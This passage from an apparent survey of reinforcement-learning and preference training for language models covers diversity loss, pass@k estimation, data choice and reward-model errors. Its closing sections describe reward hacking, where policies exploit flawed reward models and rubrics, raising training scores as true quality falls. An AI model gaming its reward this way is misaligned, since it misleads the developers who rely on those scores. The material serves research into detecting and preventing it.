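where the most likely sample has rank 0. The most likely proof thus gets 0.75 and the least likely nearly 1, while wrong proofs still get 0. Making two or three passes over each batch also helped, because clipping stops the push on likely proofs first and leaves later updates to the unlikely ones.

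Both changes improved results at large N, though the modified reward did slightly worse at one or two attempts. During training, with 32 attempts per theorem, the untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600 theorems, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and the version with both changes solved 8,065. The two trained versions also differed in the strength of the KL penalty. In a separate run, a stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large N but didn't bring a substantial gain.

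A model can also lose rare solutions to problems that it continues to solve. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, using tasks where a program can tell whether two correct answers are really different. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of task. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the correct answers became less varied. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test prompts in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as low as 22.

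They then stored one example of each correct solution found during training and added a maximum-likelihood loss that weights each prompt's stored solutions equally. This improved both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes. The added loss keeps the policy from losing rare solutions that reinforcement learning finds, which is a good reason not to treat the two approaches as alternatives.

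### Methods that borrow from forward KL

Two other methods try to preserve diversity by moving towards forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues have the reference policy answer each training problem eight times. The threshold for counting a problem as mastered is six correct answers for Llama and seven for Qwen. On mastered problems, the method penalises KL(π_ref‖π) on stored correct answers. On all others, it uses reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

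The method thus imitates correct answers where they are common and uses a negative gradient where they are not. This split is close to the one that follows from the conditional claim, although the researchers chose it to prevent forgetting.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write database queries for the Bird benchmark and also tested on Spider, which has different databases. The single-attempt results come from taking the model's most likely next token at each step.

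| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward-KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

On Bird, the direction of the penalty made almost no difference. On Spider, the forward-KL method was 6.4 points better with one attempt and 5.1 points better with sixteen. None of the trained models matched the untrained one at pass@16. The stored answers may explain part of the forward-KL method's lead.

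The mathematics results are similar. With 8 to 64 attempts, depending on the test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO, 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty and 70.4% with the forward-KL method. Llama averaged 55.1%, 51.8%, 49.6% and 54.4%, in the same order. The forward-KL method avoided most of Llama's decline but didn't improve on the original model.

In a further experiment, imitating the reference policy on hard problems as well as easy ones made each attempt less reliable but better preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer in many attempts. The experiment used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two KL directions. Applying it only to problems the model had solved eight times out of eight gave an accuracy on Bird of 61.4% with one attempt and 73.5% with sixteen. Applying it to all problems gave 57.4% and 76.6%.

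Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DMPO in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and defines two distributions over that group:

p_i ∝ exp(r_i/α)

q_i ∝ exp(average log-probability per token of answer i)

It then adds the mean squared difference between p and q to GRPO's loss. Here p is the target distribution, and α controls how strongly it favours high rewards. Since all correct answers have the same target probability, the added term can raise the probability of an unlikely correct answer in the group towards that of the other correct answers.

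The researchers describe this as an approximation of forward KL, but it differs from forward KL to a global target in two ways. All answers come from the current policy, so a correct solution that is never sampled isn't reinforced. The added term also has a negative gradient. If four of eight answers are correct and α is 1, the target probability is 0.183 for each correct answer and 0.067 for each wrong one. If all eight have the same average log-probability, q is 0.125 for each, so training pushes the correct answers up and the wrong ones down.

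DMPO averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. On NP-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as finding short routes, DMPO's solution quality relative to a reference solver was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. These gains are modest, and both metrics measure diversity only indirectly.

On a visual version of the optimisation problems, the new term alone reached a quality of 38.5%, GRPO alone 38.4%, and the two combined 43.1%. As in the result with stored solutions, a term that protects less common answers works best alongside reinforcement learning.

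### When every sampled answer is wrong

All of these methods need at least an occasional success. GRPO calculates the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If every answer is wrong, or every answer is correct, each reward equals the average and the numerator is zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, so all advantages are zero. Only a KL penalty could then change the policy on that prompt, by pulling it back towards the reference.

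The table shows how often a group contains at least one correct answer.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.0032% |

With a success rate of 1%, training is slow but possible. With a rate of one in a million, a developer would need about 125,000 groups of eight to expect one useful group.

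Groups without a signal are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem for two popular training sets and found that only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both correct and wrong answers. The rest were too easy or too hard for the reward to produce any gradient.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the boundary by training models on a single logic puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved one puzzle in 5 of 16 attempts and another in 1 of 16. Training on either puzzle quickly raised its success rate and also improved its performance on other puzzles of the same type. On a third puzzle, it failed every initial attempt. After 300 training steps, its success rate was still zero, and the length and entropy of its answers had hardly changed.

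When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, training only on correct answers doesn't help because there are none. Training on the wrong answers can still change the model if each has a fixed weight of −1, but the samples don't indicate what the correct answer is. Xiong and colleagues found that such updates do harm. In their experiments with Llama, REINFORCE improved most when they removed problems whose sampled answers were all wrong, while removing those whose answers were all correct helped little.

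One paper attributes most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to ignoring groups in which every answer is wrong. But in the same paper, subtracting each problem's average reward, which also gives these groups zero weight, didn't improve the reward on its own. The harm from all-wrong groups is well supported, but ignoring them may not fully explain GRPO's advantage.

Many experiments select problems in advance, which avoids the case where the model never samples a correct answer. For the optimisation tasks, the DMPO researchers kept only training problems that the starting model solved 5% to 80% of the time. He and colleagues took most of their theorems from a set already solved by an earlier search that used a great deal of compute. The reported gains therefore provide little evidence about problems that a model never solves.

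Supplying correct answers that a model doesn't find itself is not always enough for it to learn. Mu and colleagues replaced some of the models' wrong attempts at overly difficult problems with correct solutions from another source. This gave GRPO a reward difference to learn from, but the models still struggled to learn from these problems.

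## How to measure where the reward peak sits

Before training, a developer can sample from the reference policy to estimate how often it reaches the reward peak. On tasks without checkable answers, the estimate also depends on a reward model, which may be wrong about the rare responses the estimate is meant to count.

### The best reward among N samples

The simplest test is to draw N responses to each prompt, score them and keep the highest score. Plotting the average of these highest scores against N gives a curve whose shape depends on how common the best responses are.

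One pool of samples is enough for the whole curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort a pool of K responses from the lowest score to the highest. The best of N random draws from the pool is then the j-th response with probability

choose(j − 1, N − 1) / choose(K, N)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The main cost is generating and scoring the pool. Theirs had 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, or 128,000 responses.

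The table shows the calculated curve for a task where ordinary responses have a reward of 0.5 and peak responses have a reward of 1.

| Probability of a peak response | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No response is better than 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

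An early plateau suggests the overlap case, and a steady climb suggests a rare peak. A flat, low line is ambiguous because the model may never sample the best responses, or there may be nothing better to find. If an answer from a person or a stronger model scores clearly higher than everything in the pool, better responses exist that the model did not sample.

A plateau can also be misleading. Gui and colleagues prove that if two tasks differ only in their top fraction δ of responses, their curves differ by at most N · δ times the range of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a better response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the curve by at most 0.0064 at N = 64. They therefore advise against extrapolating a curve beyond the size of its pool.

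The best reward can rise as more samples are drawn even without a separate group of excellent responses. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Whether such a gain is worth training for depends on β, since a response k times rarer than another needs a reward lead of more than β · ln k to make up for its rarity.

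### Success rates on checkable tasks

When a program can check answers, the developer can count successes directly. For a problem with c correct answers among n samples, Wu and colleagues, who sorted tasks by pass@k, use the standard unbiased estimator:

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 64 samples, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.44. Putting the observed success rate of 1/32 into 1 − (1 − p)^16 gives 0.40, and this shortcut underestimates pass@16 on average. The estimator needs at least k samples per problem.

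The coverage coefficient averages 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal response. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N sampling misses every optimal response with probability at most

coverage coefficient / N

The bound follows because the chance of N failures, (1 − p)^N, is at most e^(−pN), which is less than 1/(pN). The bound is loose, and a developer can divide it by 2.7 because e^(−pN) is never more than 1/(e · pN).

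The next table compares two problems, one with a success rate of 0.3 and one with a success rate of 0.002.

| Calculated quantity | Success rate 0.3 | Success rate 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@16 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| Expected samples until the first correct answer | about 3 | 500 |
| Bound on the chance of missing with 1,000 samples | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Actual chance of missing with 1,000 samples | almost 0 | 0.14 |
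| Random pairs with one correct and one wrong answer | 42% | 0.4% |

The first problem is an overlap case. Sixteen samples almost always include a correct answer, so best-of-N distillation on the model's own samples should work well. A negative gradient is optional, though it may help preserve the variety of correct answers.

The second problem is a rare-peak case for a developer who can draw hundreds of samples. One round of best-of-16 distillation could raise the success rate to at most 3.2%. A contrastive loss on randomly sampled pairs would also provide little training signal, because only 40 of 10,000 pairs would contain both a correct and a wrong answer. The better choice is repeated training on fresh samples, with large groups and a negative gradient on wrong answers. With 512 samples per group, about 64% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. Partial credit or worked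 solutions from a stronger model could also help, and a developer limited to 16 samples would probably need one of them.

A small sample with no correct answers doesn't show whether the reference model rarely produces them or the sample missed them by chance. If all 64 sampled answers are wrong, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. At a success rate of 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

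The estimate of 1/p is also infinite when no sample succeeds. One solution is to keep sampling until r answers are correct and divide the number of samples by r. This estimate is unbiased, and its relative error is about 1/√r. With r = 10, the error is about 30%, and sampling takes an average of 33 samples for the first problem and 5,000 for the second. If the model never solves a problem, sampling never ends, so the developer has to set a limit on the number of samples and report any problem that reaches it as unresolved.

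A high pass@k also doesn't show how the model solves a problem. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct responses, not on how that probability is divided among them. The model may still rarely use the most reliable method, as may have been the case with longer reasoning in Qwen3-4B.

### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose every problem in one test set has a success rate of 0.151. In another set, half the problems have a rate of 0.3 and half 0.002. Single attempts succeed equally often on both sets, but the sets need different training.

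| Calculated quantity | All problems at 0.151 | Half at 0.3, half at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| pass@16 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Coverage coefficient | 6.6 | 252 |

Even the pass@16 of 0.51 is misleading by itself, because a set in which every problem had a success rate of 4.4% would give the same figure, and no problem in the mixed set has a rate near 4.4%. The coverage coefficient shows that some problems are hard, but a few of them can determine most of its value. In a set of 1,000 problems, one problem with a success rate of 1 in a billion raises the coefficient to at least a million.

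The hard problems also supply few of the correct answers for training, as in Chaudhry's counting experiment. If the developer draws 5,000 samples for each half of the mixed set, about 1,500 correct answers come from the easier half and 10 from the harder half.

Real test sets contain such mixtures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average pass@k across problems improved much more slowly, with −log(pass@k) falling as a power of k. A few problems with very low success rates caused the difference.

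*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a power law for the average of 1 − pass@k across problems from the share of problems with success rates near zero. If the averaged curve is a straight line on log-log axes, the set therefore probably contains many such problems.

With n samples per problem, success rates between 0 and 1/n are too low to measure individually. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the measured rates, constraining it to put the observed share of problems below 1/n. On synthetic data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less sampling than fitting a line to the curve. It can predict how many very hard problems there are without identifying them. The prediction relies on the fitted shape continuing below 1/n, where there are no individual measurements to check it.

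A developer choosing a training method will find success rates for each problem more useful than any average. The developer can then use the model's own correct answers on easy problems, draw more samples on hard ones, and find outside solutions for those the model never solves.

### Where the preference data lie

For open-ended tasks, a developer may already have a preference dataset. The developer can compare the likelihood the reference policy assigns to the preferred responses with the likelihood it assigns to its own samples. The difference shows how far the data are from what the model writes. Scoring an existing response takes little compute because it requires only one pass through the model and no generation.

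The comparison has to account for length, since a long response is nearly always less likely as a whole than a short one. Length can also bias the likelihood per token, because later tokens in a long text are often easier to predict. It is better to compare a response with the model's own samples of similar length.

A low likelihood per token shows that the preferred responses are rare under the reference model, but the highest-reward responses may not be. The preferred responses may be mediocre, or they may be good answers in an unfamiliar style. We also can't infer much about the total probability of all equally good responses from the likelihood of one. If there are 10^40 ways to word a good answer and each has a probability of 10^−42, the model gives a good answer 1% of the time, even though each wording is extremely rare.

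The separate measure that Tajwar and colleagues give for the position of the peak, a divergence between π_ref and exp(r), is hard to use in practice. If q is exp(r) rescaled to sum to one, then

KL(π_ref‖q) = log Σ exp(r) − average reward under π_ref − entropy of π_ref

The first term requires a sum over every possible response. It is the same for all reference policies, so a comparison between two policies depends only on their average reward and entropy. Neither measures how often a policy produces the best response.

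### Fresh or static data

Comparing the quality of fresh samples and existing dataset responses is more useful than comparing their likelihoods. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this quality comparison to test which of the two to train on.

One study ran DPO on three models with two kinds of data. The static data came from UltraFeedback and the on-policy data from the model being trained. A single preference model, PairRM, labelled both. The study then measured each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with a correction for length.

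Training on on-policy data improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for static data. Zephyr-7B gained more from static data, improving by 12.7 points, compared with 5.6 for on-policy data. But after Zephyr had trained on static data, a second round of training improved it by 12.5 points with on-policy data and only 3.0 with more static data.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely samples good responses, so diverse data helps. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can generate good responses itself, and high-quality data helps more.

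To separate diversity from freshness, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the static data but less diverse. Zephyr gained 5.4 points when these responses were used in the first round of training and 8.6 when they were used in a second round after static data. Static data gave gains of 12.7 in the first round and 3.0 in the second. This supports the two-stage account, since the Llama-3 responses were not on-policy for Zephyr either. But diversity may not be the only cause. A dataset with responses from many models may also contain pairs with larger differences in quality, which are easier to learn from.

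Their algorithm for finding the boundary between the stages needs two on-policy and two static responses per prompt. The preference model compares each on-policy response with each static one, which makes four comparisons. If the static responses win more often over all prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on static data. Otherwise, it should train on its own samples. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model's own responses won, along with the gains from each kind of data. (One caption in the paper defines this score the other way round, but only this definition fits the algorithm and the results.)

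| Starting point | Own responses won | Gain from static data | Gain from on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after static data | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after on-policy data | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

The algorithm chose the better data, or the less harmful data, for 14 of 15 starting points across five models, though some of the differences were small. The exception was Zephyr after on-policy training. Sun and colleagues found that its own responses won 46% of length-controlled comparisons with the static ones, so the algorithm might have chosen correctly if it had corrected for length. The algorithm failed more seriously with SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss. It recommended on-policy data for Llama-3 after static training, but the model's win rate fell from 28.9%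 to 12.7%.

The two stages only partly match the overlap, rare-peak and unsampled cases. A model in the first stage resembles the unsampled case, because fresh samples contain too few good responses and these have to come from the dataset. But the algorithm measures which source is better on average, and two responses per prompt give almost no information about a rare peak.

The stage can be a misleading sign of how common the reward peak is. Suppose a model answers 30% of problems correctly and the dataset answers 60% correctly. Counting ties as half, the model wins 35% of comparisons, which puts it in the first stage although it is an overlap case. Now suppose the model succeeds 0.2% of the time and the dataset contains no correct answers. The model wins 50.1% of comparisons, which puts it in the second stage although its peak is rare. The algorithm's data recommendation is still reasonable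 in both cases.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when the reward peak was in less likely regions of the reference policy. In their length tasks, the model could improve gradually because any slightly shorter sample earned more reward. A weak chat model may not be able to improve this way, and Sun and colleagues compared its samples with a dataset that already contained better answers. They tested only contrastive losses, so their results don't show when maximum likelihood is enough.

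### Short pilot runs

A developer can also compare the methods by training two copies of the reference policy, one with Pref-FT and one with DPO. Both runs should use the same pairs, so that they differ only in the loss, apart from a learning rate tuned separately for each. If DPO does clearly better, a negative gradient is useful for this task and data, although where the reward peak sits may not be the reason.

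*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how much a pilot's results can depend on its set-up. Li trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

A pilot on the small model would have picked the wrong method for the large one. DPO won where correct answers were already common, but this may not count against the conditional claim because the two methods used different data. Supervised fine-tuning copied the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs that the models generated themselves. The 7B supervised run is close to the combination that Tajwar and colleagues did not test, where the reference policy reaches the peak but the data differ from what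 it writes. Copying another style may have cancelled out any benefit from training on correct answers.

Formatting can distort a comparison too. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the required format exactly, but 62.9% under a more flexible rule. Strict marking also lowered the supervised 7B model's score by 3.9 points. A pilot with strict marking can therefore end up measuring which loss teaches the format faster.

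The differences between methods may also disappear on another task. For 1.5B models, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on a harder mathematics benchmark. A tie on the harder benchmark wouldn't show that maximum likelihood is good enough, because the models had hardly been trained for it.

Li ran about 240 pilots of this kind in roughly 235 GPU-hours, which is little enough compute that a developer can repeat each one. Repeats are necessary because DPO's results on the 3B model varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the method compared with DPO varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of nearly 3 points.

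The length of a pilot run is harder to get right. The first steps of Pref-FT and DPO point in the same direction, so a very short run can't distinguish them. A somewhat longer run can make the wrong method look better. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that methods that look better with little compute can end up worse with more, because they level off at different points. Its individual runs on 8B models took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, so for reinforcement learning a pilot may cover only a small part of the full run.

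The developer should track each model's average reward and how often it produces top responses, because DPO can raise the average while making the best response rarer.

### When the rare peak is an error of the reward model

All of these measurements except checkable success rates rely on a judge, usually a learned reward model whose training data often come from the reference policy. If a type of response has a probability of 0.002 under that policy, a dataset of 10,000 sampled pairs contains only about 40 examples of it. The reward model therefore extrapolates more when scoring rare responses than common ones, and taking the best of many samples selects responses whose scores are too high.

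*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an example of a false peak. A model assigns three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest learned reward. Applying best-of-N selection to these numbers gives the following averages.

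| N | Learned reward | True quality | Rare response selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.40 | 99% |

The learned reward keeps climbing, as it would with a real rare peak, while true quality falls after N = 4. A developer who saw only the learned reward might choose a strongly mode-seeking method, which would reach the bad response faster. Here maximum likelihood with a small N would be safer because it can't move as far from the reference model.

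Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model suffers from such reward hacking when N is large. Training produces the same pattern. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy learned from a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. The policy's score under a separate, more trusted evaluation peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%.

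In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. In their theory, the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the target policy π* gives 63% of the probability to the top tenth of responses by learned reward and less than 1% to the bottom half, so errors in the bottom half have almost no effect.

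The damage depends on the type of error. If the reward model ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse order but is otherwise correct, the average true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.89 at β = 0.1, and from 0.99 to 0.91 at β = 0.01. The policy still produces good responses, but not the best ones. The loss is much larger when a poor response gets a top score, as in the three-response example.

Zhang and colleagues also show that errors in the reward can change which training method performs better. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base either by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses or by GRPO with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics, which the researchers then refined by comparing several pairs of excellent and varied responses. The table shows percentage win rates against Qwen3-8B.

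| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| GRPO, initial rubrics | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO, refined rubrics | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

With the initial rubrics, supervised fine-tuning won in two of the three domains. With the refined rubrics and the same starting model, GRPO won in all three. So if maximum likelihood beats reinforcement learning in a pilot, the cause may be a poor reward model rather than high-reward responses being common under the reference model. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so some of GRPO's gain may reflect that model's preferences.

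Training a reward model on responses from stronger models gives it more examples near the peak, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward model may learn superficial features of those models' writing. Rubrics are meant to avoid this, but policies can exploit them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something. After training, responses met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about what to avoid, down from 51.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, although the analysis doesn't establish that the rubrics caused this.

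Reward models can misjudge common responses as well as rare ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an example in which the reward model overrates a response that is already common. A small shift towards that response cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the learned reward reached 0.87. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that a poor response with a mediocre learned reward can still slow training if it starts out more likely than the best response. A developer who sees an early plateau should therefore check the reward model too.

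Severe errors among top-scoring responses may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on code generation. With InternLM2-7B as the reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave accuracy 17 points lower than choosing one at random. But a pool of 32 rarely contains responses with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so these results can't rule out errors among such rare responses.

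One remedy is to make the reward model's scores more conservative. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give lower scores to best-of-N winners while still fitting the original preference data. On a summarisation task, this raised the win rate of best-of-N responses against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. However, scores that are too conservative could hide a real peak among rare responses.

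The most direct check is to have people, or an automatic checker if one exists, compare best-of-N winners at large N with ordinary samples in a blind test. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of at least 60% would be fairly good evidence that the high-scoring responses are better. If the winners at N = 256 are no better than those at N = 4, the developer should improve the reward model before choosing a loss.
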